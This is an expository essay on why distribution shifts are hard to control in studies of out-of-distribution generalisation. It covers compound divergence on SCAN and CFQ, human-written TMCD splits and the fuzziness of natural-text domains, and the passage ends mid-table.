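# Why domain shift is hard to control, and what this means for the study of out-of-distribution generalisation

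## What a distribution shift is and what it takes to control one

In machine learning, a distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model learns from and the distribution of the data it later handles. For example, a spam filter trained on one person's mail faces a distribution shift when it is used on another person's mail. A model generalises out of distribution when it continues to work despite such a difference. Researchers test for this by training a model on one kind of data, testing it on another, and measuring how far its score falls.

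The fall is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how much the experimenter knew about the difference between the two kinds of data and how much of it they chose. They may have chosen all of it in an artificial test language, but with real-world reviews, medical records or photographs they mostly accepted the differences already in the data.

### Domains and the ways they differ

Let $X$ be an input and $Y$ its correct output. On a shopping site, $X$ could be the text of a review and $Y$ whether the customer liked the product. People who work on language use "domain" loosely, for a topic, a genre, a level of formality or a medium. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that the word has no settled meaning and defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, which gives a probability to every pairing of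 an input with an output. A model is trained on a source domain $S$ and tested on a target domain $T$. A domain shift is any case where $P_S(X,Y) \neq P_T(X,Y)$.

A joint distribution allows the same input to have different outputs, which a simpler fixed rule from inputs to outputs does not. For example, "A bit slow, but it works" might come from a satisfied customer or a disappointed one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore lets the label at each input $x$ follow a conditional distribution $P(Y \mid X=x)$, which allows for noisy labels and for causes that the input doesn't record. The fixed rule $y=f(x)$ is the special case where one label has probability 1 at each input.

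The joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

and the standard types of shift differ in which factor moves:

- **Covariate shift:** $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ doesn't. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night.
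- **Label shift:** $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ doesn't. After a bad product launch the complaints read as complaints always did, but there are three times as many of them.
- **Concept shift:** $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, in the pure case with $P(X)$ as before. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and a compliment to mascara.

The mascara example comes from Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on how language models generalise. The review uses "label shift" for what most of the literature, and the list above, calls concept shift.

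Which type a shift belongs to depends partly on what counts as the input. Adding the word "software" or "mascara" to the front of each review makes the two phrases different inputs, which turns the concept shift into a covariate shift. Real changes of domain also seldom involve only one type of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) takes up the criticism that neither covariate shift alone nor label shift alone is enough for common adaptation tasks, and studies a type that includes both. Hupkes and colleagues note that a change of text domain often alters the labelling by accident, but they still classify such studies as covariate shift if the task stays the same. This classification is a convention for sorting papers rather than a finding about the data.

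### Rare inputs and impossible ones

Researchers usually test a model in-distribution. They shuffle the data, hold some back, and score the model on the held-back part. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing draws the test data from a different distribution. The difference can be anything from a mild change in proportions to inputs that could never have appeared in training. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) sorts these cases by support, the set of inputs to which a distribution gives nonzero probability.

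In the mild case, the test inputs all lie within the training support and only their frequencies differ. Suppose no input is more than $\kappa$ times as likely in the test data as in the training data, and the correct labels stay the same. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\text{loss}\right] \le \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\text{loss}].$$

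If reviews that mention a refund go from 1% of the data to 20%, and nothing else changes, the expected error can grow at most twentyfold, which is a weak guarantee.

When a shift is out of support, some set of inputs has positive probability in the test and zero in training, so no finite $\kappa$ exists. (*Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which training and test inputs don't overlap at all.) The training data don't determine the correct outputs for those inputs, which is why *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed without an assumption that ties source to target. For example, in a small experiment in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), networks trained only on the inputs 0 and 1 predicted well at those two points, but their predictions in between varied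 with the random seed. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the training inputs made their behaviour across the interval much more predictable. An input doesn't have to be extreme to be out of support, since 0.5 lies between the two original training points.

Netanyahu and colleagues use the term out-of-combination for a special case in which the input has two parts. Training covers each part separately, but the test pairs them in ways that training doesn't cover. Without further assumptions, this can be as hard as any other out-of-support problem. Tests of compositional generalisation, the handling of new combinations of known parts, are designed to create this situation.

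The label "OOD" on a benchmark doesn't settle which of these cases applies. *TabularMath* (2026) builds tables of numbers from school maths problems, sorts the rows by answer, trains on the low answers and tests on the high ones. With at most 128 training rows, 96.2% of the test answers lie above every answer in training. Yet for 82.3% of the test questions every input number falls inside the range that training covered. The shift is drastic in the outputs and mild in the inputs. (Even "inside the range" is weaker than "inside the support", since the particular combination of numbers may still be new.)

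### Two running examples

The first example is sentiment classification. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) studies classifiers that decide whether an online review is positive or negative, and starts from the observation that people express sentiment differently in different domains. A reviewer might praise a book as "well-written" and a gadget as "reliable", for example. According to *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018), the dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews each for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. A classifier trained on the book reviews must then classify reviews from another domain, such as kitchen appliances. In later work, *PERL* (2020) adds airline reviews as "a more challenging setup".

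The other example is a toy language called SCAN. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduces it with a grammar over 13 words that produces 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "jump left" means turn left, then JUMP. The model reads a command and must output the actions.

Lake and Baroni then chose which commands to withhold from training. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the recurrent network that did best overall got 99.7% of the rest right. In another split, training included "jump" only as a bare command, along with every kind of command for walking, running and looking. The test used "jump" in longer commands, such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice", and the same architecture got 0.08% right. These networks date from 2017 and their scores are out of date, but the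 design of the test is still exemplary.

### What control requires

According to Hupkes and colleagues, where a shift comes from determines how much control the experimenter has, and so what conclusions the experiment allows. An experimenter who uses natural corpora as found controls neither the data nor the rule that divides it into training and test sets. One who takes a natural corpus and chooses how to split it, for instance by putting all the long sentences in the test set, controls only the split. One who generates all the data controls both.

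Choosing the data and the split is a good start. To say that a model fails *more* as the shift grows, and that the shift is the reason, an experimenter needs four things:

1. a variable that they can set;
2. the other relevant variables held fixed while that one moves;
3. an order on the settings, known before anybody tests a model;
4. knowledge of what the model trained on.

In SCAN, the experimenter can control the shift by varying the number of composed "jump" commands in training. Lake and Baroni did this in a follow-up to the "jump" test. The network that had done best on the original test, with 1.2%, reached 38.3% with 8 such commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. In the reviews, the experimenter can swap books for kitchen appliances, but that changes several things at once rather than a single variable, including the words, the complaints and perhaps the customers.

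Holding everything else fixed is also easier in the toy language. The grammar and the meanings stayed the same across those runs, and commands with "jump" made up 10% of training presentations however many distinct ones there were, so the gain didn't come from more practice with the word. Calderon and colleagues tried to do the same with natural text in what they call a "controlled experiment". They gave every sentiment domain the same number of training reviews and the same balance of positive and negative, but concede that style and syntax probably still change with the topic.

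Their question-answering data show that the balancing matters. They normally kept the share of unanswerable questions, which they could count directly, at 20% in each domain. When they let it vary from 5% to 40%, as it had in the original data, the largest drop from a source domain's own score rose from 6.3 to 15.7 points for one mid-sized model (RoBERTa-base), though the average drop barely changed.

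These shifts can be put in order before any network is trained. Training with no composed "jump" commands is further from the test than training with 8, which is further than training with 16. A later measure, compound divergence, extends this idea to whole datasets with a number from 0 to 1. We have no comparable way to rank kitchen reviews and airline reviews by their distance from the book reviews a classifier learned from. *PERL*'s "more challenging" is a sensible guess that most people would make, but it does not place the shift on a scale.

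That leaves knowledge of the training data, where the toy language can lose its advantage. If a network starts from random weights and trains on SCAN alone, one can count every occurrence of "jump" it has seen. But most language models are now pretrained on a huge body of general text, where they may already have seen ordinary English phrases like "jump twice", so the same test can be controlled for one model and uncontrolled for another. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tested how this exposure affects scores by replacing words in a compositional test with ones that were new to the pretrained models. Their accuracy dropped drastically, while the accuracy of models without pretraining did not.

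This problem is at least as bad in the review example. A classifier may have learned its task only from book reviews, but its pretraining text may also have included kitchen reviews, and for many large models the training data aren't public. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies in which nobody verified that the test data differ from the training data. The same difficulty arises with images. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues ask whether rising scores for CLIP, a family of models that match images to captions, reflect success on new pairings or on memorised ones. With synthetic data, they could decide which pairings the training set contained, but for the real benchmarks they had to use a public set of captioned images as a proxy for the training data.

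### Distance, difficulty and severity

The terms "further away" and "harder", applied to domains, and "worse", applied to shifts, refer to three different quantities, but people use them as if they meant the same thing.

Distance is how different two distributions are according to some chosen measure, with no model's score involved. Calderon and colleagues, for example, take the 10,000 most frequent words, leave out function words such as "the", and compare the two domains' word frequencies $P$ and $Q$ by their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

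$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. The result is zero when the frequencies match. A measure built on sentence length could put the same domains in a different order.

Difficulty is a property of a single domain, and it means how hard that domain is even for a model trained on it. In a thought experiment by Calderon and colleagues, a model trained and tested in domain B scores 80, and one trained and tested in domain C scores 70. C is more difficult, even though neither score involves a shift.

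The severity of a shift is how far a given model's score on a given task falls below a stated reference score. Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. If the reference is its score on A, the two shifts are equally severe. If the reference is the score of a model trained on the target domain, and such models score 80 on B and 70 on C, then the model from A is 5 points below the reference on B and 5 points above it on C.

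The three don't always vary together, even in SCAN. Lake and Baroni repeated the bare-command test with "turn left" in place of "jump", and the architecture that had scored 0.08% now scored 90.0%. Difficulty can't explain the failure on "jump", since the network could learn such commands almost perfectly on the random split. Nor can distance, if it is measured by the number of composed uses of the word in training, which was zero in both cases. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the left-turn action occurs throughout the training data, because "walk left" also begins with a left turn, whereas the jumping action occurs only with the bare command. A distance computed on the commands alone misses this difference. One that also counted the actions would have detected it, but a researcher would have had to think of including them.

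## How synthetic compositional tests set the size of a shift

Counting composed "jump" commands ranks a few training sets, but only for one word of one toy language. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted a number that covers every word and construction in a dataset and that an experimenter can choose in advance. Their method measures how differently the training and test sets use the basic parts (atom divergence) and how differently they combine those parts (compound divergence). The experimenter keeps atom divergence near zero and sets compound divergence to the value the experiment needs.

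### From rules to a split

They demonstrated the method on a dataset of their own, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. Each comes with a formal query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. The model must turn the question into the query, a task called semantic parsing.

A computer program generated all the questions by applying rules from a set of 443 (SCAN needs only 38). Some rules build English phrases, and others turn pieces of meaning into pieces of the query. For every question, the program recorded which rules it applied and how they fitted together, so nobody has to work out afterwards how the question was built.

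The atoms are the individual rules, and the compounds are fragments of the record that contain several rules in a particular arrangement. As an informal example, suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". Every name, verb and question form is as common in the test as in training, but the combinations are new.

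Fragments overlap, so a plain count can record the same fact twice, as it would if "jump left" only ever occurred inside "jump left twice". Keysers and colleagues therefore give a fragment less weight the more consistently it appears inside one particular larger fragment, and no weight if it always does.

The next step is to compare frequencies. Let $p_k$ be the share of the $k$-th atom or compound in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how far the two distributions overlap:

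$$C_\alpha(P,Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

$$D_{\text{atom}} = 1 - C_{0.5}(P_{\text{atom}}, Q_{\text{atom}}), \qquad D_{\text{compound}} = 1 - C_{0.1}(P_{\text{compound}}, Q_{\text{compound}}).$$

An algorithm then builds the split, starting with empty training and test sets. It adds one question at a time, picking the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It occasionally removes a question to avoid getting stuck with a bad early choice. Because some of its choices are random, the same targets can produce many different splits. Keysers and colleagues made at least three for each compound divergence target, going up from zero in steps of 0.1, and kept atom divergence at or below 0.02. Each CFQ split had about 96,000 training questions and 12,000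 test questions. The highest compound divergence they could reach was about 0.7, according to Google's blog post about the work, *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020). Splits at this upper end are called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits.

### A calculation with four commands

A language with only four commands is small enough to work through by hand:

| Command | Share of training | Share of test |
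|---|---|---|
| walk twice | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| walk left | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| jump twice | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| jump left | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the atoms are the four words, each makes up a quarter of all the words in both sets, so atom divergence is zero. For the compounds,

$$C_{0.1} = 2\,(0.4^{0.1} \times 0.1^{0.9}) + 2\,(0.1^{0.1} \times 0.4^{0.9}) \approx 0.230 + 0.696 = 0.926,$$

and compound divergence is about 0.07. Now suppose that training contains only "walk twice" and "jump left", half each, and the test contains only "walk left" and "jump twice", half each. The word frequencies still match exactly, but every term in the sum has a zero in it, so compound divergence is 1.

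A value of 0.07 may seem low for the first case, where 80% of the test consists of commands that made up only 20% of training. It is low because of the exponent, as one can see by rewriting the coefficient as an average over the test set:

$$C_{0.1} = \sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}\right)^{0.1}.$$

A combination that is equally common in the training and test sets contributes a factor of 1. The factor falls to 0.79 if the combination is ten times rarer in training, 0.63 if it is a hundred times rarer, and 0.50 if it is a thousand times rarer. If the combination is missing from training, the factor is 0. Making a combination a thousand times rarer therefore lowers the factor about as much as then deleting the few examples that remain.

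Keysers and colleagues set the exponent to 0.1 for compounds because they thought it mattered more whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequencies in training and test match. (They use 0.5 for atoms, where they do want the frequencies to match. With 0.5, the compound divergence in the table would be 0.20.) In a more extreme version of the table, where the training shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49 and the test shares are 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.01, compound divergence is 0.31. Removing the two rare commands from training raises it to 0.97. Choosing 0.1 therefore assumes that learners gain a great deal from seeing a combination just a few times.

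### How accuracy fell

The experiments used three architectures that were standard in 2019, and trained each from scratch. One was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with an attention mechanism. The others were the Transformer, on which today's language models are based, and a variant called the Universal Transformer. Their mean accuracies, in percent, were:

| Architecture | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
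|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Between these extremes, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. On CFQ, divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits. On SCAN the networks stayed close to 100% accuracy up to a divergence of about 0.2, but on CFQ they did not. These scores are historical and don't show how a current model would perform. The results still matter because an experimenter could choose a divergence, build a split to match, and roughly predict the average accuracy.

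A person reading the questions would have struggled to make the same prediction. Keysers and colleagues print random samples from the two halves of an MCD split, and both are full of convoluted questions about film producers' spouses and directors' siblings. The shift is barely visible in these samples, even though it is drastic by their measure. The networks still got more than 95% on random splits with a tenth as many training examples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain their low accuracy on MCD splits.

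The method does not hold everything else fixed. In the CFQ MCD splits, training queries were on average only 73% to 84% as long as test queries, whereas in the random split the lengths were about equal. These networks are known to struggle with longer outputs, so length could have explained the fall in accuracy. Keysers and colleagues found that the length ratios accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation. But length clearly has some effect of its own. When they trained on short queries and tested on long ones, accuracy was lower than expected from a compound divergence of only 0.18.

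### Settings built into the generator

Compound divergence is a summary of counts, and the algorithm has to search for a split that produces the desired value. If the data come from a generator, the experimenter can instead set the size of the shift in the generator. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with binary search trees, which store smaller numbers to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. The tree can be balanced or lopsided depending on the order in which the numbers arrive, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how lopsided it is. At $\alpha = 0$ the trees are like those in training, positive values make them more skewed, and negative values make them more balanced.

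He and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on such tasks. The trained model outperformed the original at every setting of $\alpha$ they tried, but the gain was largest on balanced trees and smaller on skewed ones. Moving $\alpha$ away from zero in either direction takes the test further from the training data, but only one direction seems to make the task harder. He and colleagues suggest that a skewed tree requires the model to keep track of more steps. Researchers can set $\alpha$ precisely, but changing it alters both the test's distance from the training data and its difficulty.

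Their main experiment varied what the model practised. One copy trained on single operations, such as one insertion into a list or tree, and another on sequences of operations. Practice on single operations often improved those operations but did little for sequences, whereas practice on sequences helped with both. To explain this, He and colleagues derive a bound much like the one with $\kappa$ for test inputs that stay within the training support. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's error rate on single steps, let $q(c)$ be the share of single-step training that presents situation $c$, and let $\mu_t(c)$ be the probability of facing $c$ at step $t$ of a $T$-step task if there has been no mistake so far. Then

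$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon, \qquad C_T = \sup_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}.$$

The factor $C_T$ is at least $T$ as long as the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. With a 1% error rate on single steps, the best guarantee for a 20-step task is therefore a failure rate of at most 20%. The guarantee weakens if long tasks lead to situations that are rare in single-step practice, and disappears if those situations never occur there, such as a choice between several operations that are all ready to run.

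Length is another convenient setting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, used it to compare two ways of learning the same task, which was to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and give the answer modulo 10. Both learners were small Transformers that wrote out their steps. A chain-of-thought model reads everything written so far. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. Training included only computations below a limit of 595 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the test went far beyond it:

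| Length of computation, as a multiple of the limit | Recursive model, % correct | Chain-of-thought model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1.0–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2.0–2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 3.0–5.0 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| over 5.0 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

There are ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10%. In each row, the shift in computation length is the same for both models, but it is far less severe for the recursive model. That model's inputs are mostly subproblems no longer than those it trained on, so they barely change for much of this range. Its accuracy drops most in the last row, where some subproblems are longer than those in training. Even for a quantity as simple as length, we have to decide what to measure, and the right choice depends on what the model takes as input.

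Because Yang and colleagues controlled the generator, they could also test why the chain-of-thought model failed. In one experiment, they made an intermediate value always equal the final answer in the training data, then broke this link in the test data. The chain-of-thought model's record contained the intermediate value, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%. It gave the intermediate value as its answer in 92.7% of test cases. The value was not available to the recursive model when it produced the final answer, and its accuracy was still 87.3%.

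### What counts as a combination

The calculation with four commands took words as atoms and pairs of words as compounds. Suppose we instead treat "twice" and "left" as instances of one category, "modifier". Then the only compounds are "walk + modifier" and "jump + modifier", and each makes up half of the compounds in both training and test. The split's compound divergence falls from 1 to 0, although the commands are the same.

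For CFQ and SCAN, the natural choice is to count the rules that generated the data. For other datasets, researchers have to decide what to treat as atoms and compounds. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses annotated videos, with 97 classes of verb and 300 classes of noun as atoms, and its split has a compound divergence above 0.6. In *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (2023), the compounds are whole words and the atoms are morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) applies the method to Europarl, a corpus of natural text for translation, and treats grammatical relations between words as compounds. Its most extreme splits have a divergence of exactly 1, but this doesn't make them harsher tests than the CFQ splits at 0.7,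 because the two divergences are calculated from different kinds of atoms and compounds.

A new combination can also have the same effect as a familiar one. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. One function sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels, and a third returns the most frequent letter. The data generator has a bias setting from 0 to 1, and raising it makes functions appear in different positions in the training and test sequences. Accuracy fell steadily as they raised the bias.

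Pruthi and colleagues also noticed that some of the unseen sequences were equivalent to sequences from training. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, keeping the vowels, taking the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter, sorting and then keeping the vowels. Models trained only on final answers owed most of their apparent success to such equivalences, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence. Counting which functions follow which would not distinguish the equivalent sequences from those that do something new.

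Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) challenge compound divergence most directly, in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They generated over a hundred variants of SCAN that differ in "type diversity", their term for the number of different constructions that can produce a given type of phrase. More diversity led to better generalisation. In these data accuracy also rose with compound divergence, the opposite of what Keysers and colleagues had found.

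Under the formula, compound divergence can rise even if the new training commands are exactly the variety that the model needed. Suppose someone replaces half of a training set with commands whose combinations never occur in the test. Every $p_k$ for a test combination is then half as large, so the coefficient is multiplied by $0.5^{0.1} \approx 0.93$ and the divergence goes up. Keysers and colleagues kept the grammar fixed and changed only how they divided its output, whereas Moisio and colleagues changed the dataset itself. Both results may well be right. If so, compound divergence is a reasonable guide within one dataset but a poor one across datasets.

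### One number for many questions

Even within one dataset, splits with almost the same divergence can differ a lot in difficulty. The three CFQ MCD splits have divergences between 0.69 and 0.71. The 2019 networks scored between 29% and 37% on one of them but averaged 15% to 19% over all three, so the other two must have been much harder. The divergences of the SCAN MCD splits are even closer, at 0.736, 0.734 and 0.735, but in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* the pretrained language model T5 scored 24.6%, 34.1% and 11.1% on them.

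Bogin, Gupta and Berant fine-tuned four pretrained models on many splits of five semantic-parsing datasets to find out what makes a particular question hard (*Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, 2022). The models tended to fail on the same questions. Depending on the dataset, all four were right or all four were wrong in 75% to 87% of cases, compared with the 16% to 57% expected if their errors were unrelated. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the question and the training set, and little from which of the four models is used.

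Bogin and colleagues then proposed a rule for predicting it. They draw the correct program as a tree and examine its local structures, which are small connected pieces such as a function and its argument. For each piece $s$ in a test program $z$, they look for the most similar piece $s'$ in the training programs. The program is only as easy as its least familiar piece:

$$\text{easiness}(z) = \min_{s \in z}\; \max_{s' \in \text{training}}\; \text{sim}(s,s').$$

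Identical pieces have a similarity of 1. If two pieces differ in a single symbol, their similarity depends on how much the two symbols' neighbours overlap in training. All other pairs get 0. For example, a program that places "exists" directly under "or" can still be easy even if training never does so, as long as training places "some" there and otherwise uses "some" and "exists" in similar ways. The rule would also fit the "jump" test in SCAN, where "jump" had no neighbours in training and so resembled nothing.

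The rule was a better predictor of average accuracy on a split than compound divergence, which Bogin and colleagues computed from the programs alone. Across 124 splits of COVR, a rule-generated dataset, the correlation with accuracy was 0.79 for the rule and 0.36 for compound divergence. Across 50 splits of another dataset, Overnight, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.60. One likely reason is that compound divergence is a kind of average over the whole test set, while a single wrong part makes a whole program wrong.

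Bogin and colleagues also tested the rule by intervention. On COVR, the models averaged 94.6% on splits that only separated program templates. Accuracy fell to 19.7% when the researchers held out whole families of similar parent–child structures, but was 92.6% when they held out only a random half of each family. This is a fully controlled shift, and it suggests that a missing combination does little harm if training includes a close relative. However, the rule is based only on the program, not on how the question is phrased, and it predicted failures less well when people had rewritten the questions in their own words.

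If all these tests measured one ability, they should rank models similarly. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* checks this with six modelling approaches and 18 splits of four datasets, two generated by rule and two written by people. For each pair of splits, it compares the rankings of the six approaches using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.22, which means that two splits put about nine of the 15 pairs of approaches in the same order. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold for high agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in training, since repeated runs on the same split had a $\tau$ of only 0.76.

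The gap between two models' scores can depend heavily on which synthetic test is used. T5 and BART, both pretrained, scored 82.9% and 78.6% on the generalisation test of COGS, a rule-generated dataset of English sentences and their meanings, but 95.0% and 0.4% on the "jump" test of SCAN. Exposure during pretraining may have helped T5, and *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) treats this kind of leakage as a reason not to rely on such partitions for large language models. But BART is pretrained too, so exposure can't fully explain the difference.

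Using the same splitting strategy didn't raise agreement between splits much. Splits of different datasets made by the same strategy agreed at 0.32 on average, and splits of the same dataset made by different strategies at 0.38. The gap is small and there were only six approaches, but these results don't suggest that the strategy matters more than the data. Splits of human-written data agreed best with each other, at 0.54. Splits of rule-generated data agreed with each other at 0.22, and with splits of human-written data at 0.19.

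### Questions written by people

*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) made the human-written splits possible by applying compound divergence to questions that no grammar had generated. Its datasets, such as GeoQuery, which covers American geography, pair each question with a formal query. Nobody knows which rules, if any, a person followed in writing "how much population does Texas have", but the query has a known syntax. Shaw and colleagues therefore count atoms and compounds only in the queries. "Longest" and "river" are atoms, and "longest(river)" is a compound. They call the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split because the query is the target that the model must produce.

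First, they gave up measuring the wording. Two questions with the same query may have almost no words in common, and a TMCD split neither limits nor records how much the phrasing differs between training and test. A model may therefore fail on unfamiliar phrasing even when it can handle the combination in the query.

Shaw and colleagues also relaxed the condition on atoms. They require only that every atom in the data occur at least once in training, whereas Keysers and colleagues kept atom frequencies nearly equal in training and test. An atom could therefore be common in the test and appear only once in training, so a wrong answer might reflect a rare atom rather than a new combination. Their algorithm starts with a random split and swaps examples until it meets the condition on atoms. It then swaps pairs to increase compound divergence until no swap helps, so it yields one extreme split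 instead of a graded series.

Compositional splits can lower accuracy a lot, but which split is harder depends on the dataset, even for the same model. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, T5 scored 92.5% on the standard split of GeoQuery and 54.1% on the TMCD split. It still scored 91.0% on a template split, where no query pattern occurs in both training and test. On Spider, a collection of human-written database questions, the template split was harder than the TMCD split. T5 scored 39.6% on the template split and 47.2% on the TMCD split, compared with 68.0% on a random one.

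This method needs a formal query for each question, but the product reviews have only a positive or negative label. One could still run a grammatical parser over the book and kitchen reviews and count pairs of related words as compounds. But the two domains use different words, such as "well-written" for books and "blender" for kitchen products, so atom divergence would not stay near zero. Keysers and colleagues required it to stay near zero to keep the effects of changing domain out of their measure.

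## Why natural domains have no built-in order of severity

Switching from book reviews to another kind of review changes the words, the complaints and perhaps the customers at once. It may also change the website, the usual length and tone of a review, and the rule that turns a rating into "positive" or "negative". Airline reviews and kitchen reviews differ from book reviews in many of these ways, but by different amounts. To say which shift is more severe before testing a model, we would have to combine all these changes into one number. The data alone don't determine how to do that, because the right way depends on the model.

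### What the name of a domain leaves open

Defining a domain as a joint distribution is precise, but every collection of texts has a joint distribution, so the definition doesn't tell us where one domain ends and another begins. Nor do the looser uses of the word. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, proposed thinking of a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as a sample from a "variety space",

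$$\mathcal{D} \sim P(X, Y \mid V),$$

where $V$ stands for all the factors that shape the data, such as dialect, topic, genre, and the age and gender of the author. A domain is then a region of this space with fuzzy edges. However, Plank says that we know neither how many factors there are nor what they all are. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, add the biases of annotators to the list, and suggest replacing the word "domain" with "variety". They also ask whether Twitter is one domain or many. (Plank still used the variety space in a 2026 talk, *Beyond the Standard*.)

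Plank's experiment suggests that Twitter contains many domains. She trained part-of-speech taggers (programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on) on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. One tagger labelled 90% of words correctly in one sample of tweets and 66% in another. In the first sample, 28% of the words were missing from the training articles, and in the second, 52% were. A shift from newspapers to Twitter therefore has no fixed size.

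People also find it hard to identify a domain from the text. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) asked 12 annotators, three per sentence, to assign genres and topics to 9,124 English sentences from 11 kinds of source. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For genre it was 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on passages of five sentences. For topic it was 0.52 with ten broad categories and, on single sentences, 0.42 with a hundred narrower ones. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. People would probably do better with whole documents, though many classifiers also work on single sentences.

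A dataset may not even correspond to one region of the space. In *Domain Divergences* (2020), Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues checked whether texts were closer to others from their own dataset than to texts from the nearest other dataset. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and clearly separate datasets would score well above zero. Across three tasks and eight ways of measuring closeness, the scores were between −0.28 and 0.02. The datasets, including five collections of reviews of different kinds of product, overlapped heavily.

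### Comparing domains one attribute at a time

We learn little from a domain's name, so we have to compare domains by their attributes. Researchers who construct shifts deliberately already describe them this way. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) resamples annotated data to match three chosen numbers between 0 and 1, one each for covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlation (a link between a feature and the answer that may not hold elsewhere). In *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025), each set of handwritten digits has three coordinates, for how far the digits are rotated, how their colour has changed and how much of them is covered. In both papers, the three numbers do not give a single measure of the shift's size.

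Suppose we could do the same for natural domains, and measure each one's distances $d_1, \dots, d_k$ from the source on $k$ attributes. If one domain is at least as far away as another on every attribute, and further on at least one, we can call it the larger shift. If each is further away on some attribute, we can't rank them, so this gives only a partial order.

In this invented example, a model trained on domain A must work on B, C or D, which differ from A only in vocabulary and labelling rules. Model 1 loses 10 points of accuracy per unit of change in vocabulary and 40 per unit of change in labelling. For Model 2, the losses are 40 and 10 points respectively.

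| Domain | Change in vocabulary | Change in labelling | Loss for model 1 | Loss for model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
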